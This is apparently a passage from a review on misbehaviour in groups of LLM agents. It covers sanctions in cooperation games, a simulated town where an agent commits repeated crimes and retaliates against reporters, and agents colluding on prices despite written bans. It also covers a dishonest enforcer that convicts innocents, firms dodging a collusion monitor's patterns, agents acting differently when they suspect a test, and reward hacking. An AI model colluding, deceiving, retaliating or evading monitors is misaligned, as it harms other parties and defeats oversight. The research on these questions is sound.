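Models also differ in how often they give up points to express disapproval. In Chen's experiments, when a member of their own group cheated, all the agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up a point to disavow it, compared with 12 per cent of those on Sonnet 5.5 and none on Opus 5.5.

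### Punishment that lowers contributions

The option to punish, which helps people cooperate, has often made language models cooperate less. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, and found that the option lowered final-round contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. At three sizes, agents punished high contributors more than low ones. Revenge doesn't seem to explain this, because agents that had been punished were hardly more likely to punish in the next round.

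*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found a similar effect among other open-weight models. Final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by more than half of an agent's tokens. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

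But these groups sustained cooperation without punishment better than people usually do. People's contributions tend to decline, whereas Teo's models still gave 8 to 16 of their 20 tokens in the final round. Seven of the eleven models for which Bin Tareaf had complete results gave more at the end than at the start, and some ended up giving almost everything. Punishment could hardly raise such contributions, but it could lower them. The two studies are therefore better evidence that punishment can damage existing cooperation than that it can't restore cooperation that has failed.

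Punishment did help in a case where cooperation failed without it. In one run in *Bias Cascade* (2026), contributions without punishment fell from 46 per cent of the agents' tokens to nothing over five rounds. With punishment, they rose from 49 to 56 per cent after the first round and stayed there, although the agents didn't punish again. Punishment raised final contributions in every repeated run.

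### An offender that sanctions did not change

Even a certain fine deters only an agent that wants to avoid it. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model, that could work, talk and vote but also steal, intimidate, punch and set fire to buildings. They compared no enforcement with two kinds of punishment and with a system that blocked crimes before they took effect. The table gives totals for five runs of each:

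| Enforcement | Crimes by the agent "Anchor" | Crimes by the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 39 |
| Punishment when a report led to proof, with limited certainty | 249 | 18 |
| Punishment with certain proof from a signed record | 251 | 9 |
| Crimes blocked in advance | 0 | 0 |

Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. It also attacked agents that had reported it. The other agents committed fewer crimes under both kinds of punishment, but runs varied widely and victims seldom filed reports, so the decrease may be partly due to chance.

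In a follow-up, agents could report a crime from anywhere instead of having to go to the police station. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

The result shows that a fine deters an agent only if the agent values what the fine takes away. It doesn't show that fines never deter language models, since the offender had instructions to seek conflict. To stop an agent that doesn't value what it would lose, a group has to block the act itself. Blocking works only for acts that a program can recognise. A program can block a theft, but it can't reliably detect whether a permitted message is misleading.

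### Repairing a betrayal

A sanction can also help the victim. Chen had two members of an agent's own group target it for five rounds while the other members went along with them. Then the two offenders apologised, the offenders returned the points they had taken, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal, the agents rated how strongly they identified with their own group compared with the other, from −6 to 6:

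| Model | Nothing | Apology | Points returned | Public reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of 15 OpenAI models. Where Chen reports behaviour, it followed the ratings. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra favoured their own group by 9.3 points out of 10 after a reprimand, 6.9 after restitution, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 after none of these.

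According to Chen, this happened because the agents follow what the group approves of, and a reprimand shows them that the group rejects the betrayal. Reprimands repaired the victims' relationship with the group but not with the offenders, who still received almost nothing from victims running on the stronger models. Chen scripted the offenders' behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether a reprimand would have stopped them.

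A reprimand can also replace some individual punishment. When the group publicly condemned a cheater, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that paid to disavow it fell from 100 to 67 per cent, perhaps because the group had already expressed their disapproval.

### Exclusion, contracts and central rules

Other kinds of sanction avoid the second-order problem because they don't lower the punisher's payoff. Three contributors have a selfish reason to exclude a free rider from the public goods game, because each gets 16 instead of 12 when they divide their pot of 48 among three instead of four. But if they exclude a cooperator by mistake, its payoff drops from 16 to 10 while theirs stays at 16, so they have no selfish reason to correct the error. Exclusion is also impossible for some resources, such as a lake that anyone can reach.

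A *binding contract* makes the penalty automatic. Suppose all four agents agree that anyone who keeps its tokens must pay 3 to each of the others. A lone defector then ends up with 22 − 9 = 13, less than the 16 it would get from contributing.

A *mediator* makes agents' choices for them. It might announce that it will contribute everyone's tokens if all four agents hand over their decisions, and will contribute none otherwise. An agent that refuses gets 10 instead of 16, because there is no pot to free ride on.

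Tewolde and colleagues compared these arrangements on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation. Without any arrangement, agents averaged 0.07. They averaged 0.23 to 0.32 when they met strangers with known records, 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partners, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts. In theory, all of these except the simpler kind of record can support full cooperation if players are patient enough, so the differences probably come from how well the models used them.

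Contracts didn't benefit all models equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged a payoff of 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. The paper describes Claude as sometimes too generous.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, ran a similar comparison in a market where 18 agents had to trade to get the goods they needed. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 and had instructions to pursue only their own gain. From round 51 onwards, the researchers gradually added 16 agents that always cheated. The table gives the average honest agent's total gain:

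| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, before any planted cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| Cutting links to bad partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Central rules with fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a court | 206 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 685 |

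Ng and Shen say peer punishment came last because agents left the punishing to others (second-order free riding), but that can't be the whole explanation. If it were, agents should have earned about as much as they did with communication alone. They earned little more than half as much, even before the cheats arrived. Each unit spent on punishment destroyed 3 more, so the punishment itself may have caused much of the loss. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

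Contracts did much worse here than in the social dilemmas. Agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with communication only. Many contracts lapsed or were refused, and agents broke 21 per cent of those that came due, despite the penalty. Contracts may be worth negotiating when one covers a whole game, but not when each small trade needs its own.

### Do rules work without enforcement?

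Instructions alone sometimes change behaviour. In Vaid's programming teams, a warning from an honest colleague reduced cheating even though it carried no penalty. But instructions are less reliable when breaking them is profitable.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in a market where two firms each decided how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by dividing the market, so that each dominated one product. The researchers ran 90 simulations with no rule, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts and 90 with enforced rules. Under the enforced rules, a program checked the market for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, and could finally suspend the firm. Firms could earn their way back to good standing.

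Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs with no rule, 44.4 per cent with the written ban and 5.6 per cent with enforcement. The difference between the first two is small enough to be due to chance. With two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the average collusion score, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 2.93 with no rule to 3.60 under the written ban, then fell to 2.07 with enforcement.

Enforcement changed what the firms did, but it is less certain that customers benefited. The program looked for the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could improve their score by avoiding those patterns without competing harder. Their total profit fell by 16 per cent, but fines account for part of that. Deterrence was also incomplete, since 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or penalty.

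*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025) draws a similar conclusion from its pricing and job-queue experiments. Agents warned against collusion often kept exploring exploitative strategies if nothing in the environment enforced the warning.

Keeping a record is not enough either. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues recorded and signed every action but did nothing with the record, crime stayed at about the same level as without one.

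### When sanctions enforce the wrong rule

The deterrence condition includes the gain from breaking a rule but not whether the rule is good. In the earlier example of three sellers, a seller that undercuts the other two gains 3. With the same 90 and 10 per cent rates, a cartel could remove this gain with a fine of 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75. Public prices would make detection more accurate, so a smaller fine might be enough.

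Cartels are often unstable because their members break their promises, as some agents did in the vending-machine contests. Binding contracts and mediators would remove this source of instability if agents could use them to fix prices. A developer that gives agents these tools for cooperation therefore also has to limit what the agents can agree to.

Sanctions can silence an honest dissenter in the same way. Suppose one of four agents has a fact that would improve the group's decision and gain each member 4. If the group fines disagreement 7.5 nine times out of ten, the agent loses 6.75 on average by speaking up, which is more than the 4 it would gain. It therefore stays silent, and the group forgoes a total gain of 16. Chen's results suggest that agents would often go along with such a punishment, since they tended to follow their group in condemning or excusing a cheater.

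Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue for institutional design but acknowledge that human societies have used sanctions both for the common good and in coercive regimes. One safeguard is to punish specific harmful acts, such as taking more than an agreed catch, rather than disagreement with the group. Another is to limit the power of whoever punishes, unlike in the game in *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), where a leader can fine every member but never pays a fine itself.

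Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when the enforcer is dishonest. They divided their agents among three organisations and let one of these run the system that checked actions and judged complaints. When that organisation was honest, the system prevented all crime. When it was dishonest, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The victims kept filing complaints without success, and no agent proposed removing a member of the dishonest organisation.

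When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same attempts to cheat led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. But the researchers helped design the system they tested, and their agents had no way to attack it. Even if it works as well elsewhere, a shared record can only show whether agents followed a rule, so they could use it to enforce a cartel's minimum price as reliably as a ban on theft.

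## How reliable is the evidence?

When a group of agents does something bad, the group is not always the cause. The model may behave just as badly alone, the prompt may have pushed the agents towards the result, or the run may have been unlucky. To show that the group caused a failure, an experiment has to meet the strict definition of group misalignment, using a standard the researchers fixed in advance. The failure should also shrink when the agents can't influence one another but everything else stays the same.

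Few experiments pass every part of this test. Piatti and colleagues' agents often chose to overfish even when alone. Most pricing experiments did not check whether the sellers would refuse to fix prices. Vaid's experiment with programming teams comes closest to passing the last part, because Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw. However, many agents with the same instructions also cheated alone. Shen and colleagues ran the same model alone and in teams, but the teams differed from the lone agent in several ways at once.

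### The PIMMUR audit

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, audited a neighbouring field, in which researchers use groups of language models to simulate human societies. The name stands for six requirements:

| Principle | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, preferences or style | Every agent is an identical copy |
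| Interaction | Agents respond to one another | The prompt says that ten peers chose A, but there are no peers |
| Memory | Agents keep information between rounds | Each agent answers once |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the expected result | The prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot work out the hypothesis | The set-up copies a famous experiment |
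| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data | They compare them only with a simplified mathematical model |

In the first version of the audit, 28 of 32 papers broke at least one principle. A larger version from 2026 covers 576 studies from 350 papers, and 91.1 per cent of the studies broke at least one. Zhou and colleagues also reran five experiments after correcting their flaws:

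| Reported effect | Change in the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents come to believe fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56.1 to 32.8 per cent |
| Friendships become "balanced", so that an enemy's enemy is a friend | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading a list | Balanced groups of three fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent |
| Messages stay accurate as they pass down a chain | No instruction to be accurate | Messages lost accuracy faster |
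| Agents follow the herd | A discussion replaced the count of others' answers | Herding shrank, and vanished in some set-ups |
| A few agents attract most of the friends | Agents talked to one another but did not see how many friends each had | The pattern remained |

The paper concludes that such effects often "evaporate or reverse", but the five reruns support a weaker claim. Most of the effects shrank, one survived and none clearly reversed. The researchers also picked experiments with known flaws, so the reruns don't show how often results across the field would fail.

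Zhou and colleagues say their principles don't apply to studies of how groups of machines behave, as long as those studies don't claim that people would do the same. That exempts much of the research on group misalignment. If a company deploys eight identical agents, a test with eight identical agents is realistic. But steering and recognition can still make results misleading, because when an agent follows a hint in its prompt, this shows only that it follows instructions.

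### Agents that recognise the experiment

To test whether models recognise the experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave six recent models the instructions from each study and asked what the study was about. On average, the models identified the experiment 65.2 per cent of the time. The rate was about 84 per cent for studies of conformity, 62 per cent for markets and 47 per cent for collaboration and division of labour. An agent that recognises a conformity experiment may conform because its training data describes people conforming in such experiments.

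Some evidence suggests that agents behave differently when they recognise what an experiment is testing. In the friendship experiment, hiding the purpose lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points, while making agents talk to each other had almost no effect by itself. Agents in the original version often cited the theory of social balance in their reasoning.

Researchers have argued about how to interpret results from the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many predicted that the players would end up agreeing. The shared conventions that researchers had called emergent might therefore have come from the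 models' training data.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that, from each model's perspective, it was playing against a single partner. If every pair stuck to its first successful word, different pairs would settle on different words and the population would never agree. Small groups of stubborn agents could also overturn an established word, which would be surprising if the agents were reproducing a memorized outcome. The reply is convincing about which word wins, because familiarity with the game doesn't determine the winning word. But recognizing the game might still affect how quickly or reliably agents agree.

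Agents may also suspect a test without knowing what it measures. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected an evaluation, compared with 39 per cent of the other hazardous episodes. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obvious hazards may have made it both careful and suspicious. In *Trilemma* (2026), where agents worked for different employees in a simulated workplace, those that suspected a test were no more or less likely to deceive. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) points out that awareness of a test could make agents less restrained if they realise that their actions have no real consequences.

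An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could especially distort comparisons between teams and lone agents. A lone agent that reads a bank's whole request may suspect an ethics test, while a team member that only estimates revenue sees nothing unusual. Some of the difference in behavior would then come from that suspicion rather than from teamwork. Researchers could check by asking both kinds of agent whether they suspect a test.

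### A change of format

A result may also depend on details that seem unimportant. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent had the persona of a strategic player that wanted to maximise its long-term payoff and looked for patterns to exploit. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when the persona was in prose and 23.0 per cent when the persona was in a bulleted list. Each version had 30 runs.

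The two versions were not identical word for word. The list had a separate item telling the agent to stay strategic and competitive, which might have encouraged defection. But a third version, a small table, contained the same words, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with it as with the prose. Other models reacted differently:

| Model | Change in cooperation, prose to list | Change in cooperation, prose to table |
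|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

Testing one agent would not have revealed how sensitive a pair is to the prompt's format. Switching from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four opponents with fixed strategies, much less than when it played a copy of itself. Switching from prose to a table changed it by 59 points against the fixed opponents but only 1 point against a copy. Interaction can therefore magnify or hide the effect of a small difference in the prompt.

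Effects this large complicate any comparison between a team and a lone agent, because the two usually have different prompts. A 30-point gap could come from the format of the role descriptions. Testing several wordings of both prompts would help rule this out.

### What a robustness audit varies

A *robustness audit* repeats an experiment with reasonable changes to see whether its conclusion still holds. Ye and colleagues divide these changes into two kinds. *Representation* changes give agents the same information in another form, such as different wording, a different order of instructions or a table instead of a written history. *Design* changes alter the simulated system, including the model, the agents' goals and memory, who can interact with whom, and group size.

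If a result disappears when a list is rewritten as a paragraph, it probably depends on an accident of the set-up. A result that disappears when the group grows may still be real, but the claim has to be limited to small groups. In an earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the same team argues that showing something can happen requires the least checking, explaining why it happens requires more, and recommending a policy requires the most.

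Findings of collusion can depend on how an experiment is designed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested sellers running on versions of DeepSeek-R1. Two identical, patient sellers kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one seller was impatient and to 7 per cent when one had less data. With three patient sellers it rose to 36 per cent, but with five it was only 3 per cent. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Since real sellers differ in patience and data, experiments with identical sellers probably overstate how easily such agents collude without communicating.

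### Were the members aligned to begin with?

In November 2026, Großmann raised a more basic objection in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Studies of group misalignment define "aligned" differently, and none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. In De Marzo and colleagues' work, an aligned agent follows its own default opinion, while in Shen and colleagues' work it follows Anthropic's constitution. We cannot simply combine such results as evidence for one phenomenon. Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome, because people can call almost any harm unintended afterwards.

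Shen and colleagues answer part of this objection by comparing teams with the same model working alone, a comparison that works even if the model sometimes misbehaves alone. If a model breaks a rule in 5 per cent of tasks alone and in 40 per cent in a team, something about the team accounts for the other 35 percentage points. Großmann accepts a similar conclusion, that safety training and shared goals do not guarantee good collective behaviour.

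But even without interaction, a team may fail more often than a single agent because it makes more calls to the model. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 5 per cent of calls, and one harmful act is enough to spoil the result. Eight agents that each make one call and never communicate would then spoil 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent, of their tasks. A fairer baseline would combine the work of eight separate agents.

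Teams also tend to use more computing than single agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or outperformed teams when both had the same budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Those tests measured accuracy, not safety, but they show how a difference in resources can look like an effect of teamwork. Giving both the same step limit does not remove that difference. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison with equal step limits in which the single agent took an average of 7.2 turns and the team 27.7.

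Equal budgets create a different problem, which a formula in *PACE* (2026) makes clear. If *K* agents share *B* tokens over *T* rounds, and instructions and message histories use *C* tokens per agent, each call has

(*B* − *K* × *C*) ÷ (*K* × *T*)

tokens left for reasoning. With 100,000 tokens and *C* = 4,000, a lone agent that makes one call has 96,000. Five agents working for four rounds have 4,000 per call. A team member might then overlook a harm because it has little room to think. No single way of matching budgets is fair, so an experiment should ideally try both equal totals and equal amounts per call.

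A same-model baseline, which compares a team with a lone agent running the same model, measures the combined effect of the team's prompts, roles, computing and messages. A company needs to know this combined effect when it chooses between a team and a lone agent. To show that interaction caused a failure, researchers would have to keep the roles, prompts and number of calls the same and block only the messages.

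### Graders, small samples and old models

Language models grade many of these experiments, and few experiments have as many checks on the grading as Shen and colleagues' does. They tested whether their scores depended on the grading prompt, the length of the proposals or the choice of grader. They also tried graders without safety training and, as described earlier, had people rate some of the proposals.

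The PIMMUR audit itself relies on such judgements. It used six models to classify whether prompts steered the agents, and the models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often counted harmless personality traits as steering, so the share of studies that broke the principle against steering is only a rough estimate.

Small samples are a problem because one early choice can shape a whole run. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a simulated bank asked a trading agent six times to join it in trades. Five runs on the model Ministral 3 14B differed only in the random numbers used to generate the model's output. The agent traded as asked for none of the requests in three runs, 50 per cent in one and 83 per cent in another, so the average of 27 per cent is not close to the result of any run.

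A few runs without a failure are also weak evidence of safety. An agent that fails in 45 per cent of runs will still get through five runs without failing about one time in twenty. An agent that fails in about 10 per cent of runs will get through 30 just as often. Shen and colleagues used 15 runs for each consultancy task and 50 for each software task. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) had better controls than most experiments, including six wordings of the prompt and a harmless tool for comparison, but it used only three random seeds for its games.

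Many results also come from models that developers have since replaced, and they may not hold for newer ones. On Shen and colleagues' tasks, for example, the gap between teams and lone agents changed from one Claude model to the next. A mechanism that appears in several model families is more likely to hold in future models than any particular percentage.

### From simulations to real use

Agents in simulations have little at stake. Even when Chen's agents made sacrifices, they gave up only points. Real incidents, such as the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, have real stakes but no matching run in which one agent worked alone. The field evidence on prices comes from older software.

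Developers can narrow this gap for single models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Models showed signs of suspecting an evaluation 100 to 1,000 times as often in alignment tests as in real conversations, but in the simulated conversations the rate was close to the real one. When a kind of misbehaviour became much more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts.

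It also underestimated one form of reward hacking by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame this mainly on differences between the simulation and the real environment.

The method would be harder to use for groups. When one agent gives a different reply, the others may act differently too, so the recorded conversation no longer shows what would happen next. Researchers would have to reset every agent, and the files, tools and outside services they share, to the same starting point and run the whole group again.

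### A checklist for new claims

- What standard did the group violate, and did the researchers choose it before they saw the results?
- Did the same model meet that standard alone, with the same task and the same instructions?
- Did the team have more calls, more computing or more chances to fail than the lone agent?
- Does the failure shrink when the agents cannot see one another's messages or work?
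- Do the prompts ask for the failure or reward it, and could the agents guess what the experiment was about?
- Does the result hold with other wordings, other models and groups of other sizes?
- How many independent runs support it, counting whole runs instead of messages or decisions?
- Who or what scored the results, and did people check a sample without knowing which came from a team?
- Would agents in real use have the same tools, incentives and ways of communicating?
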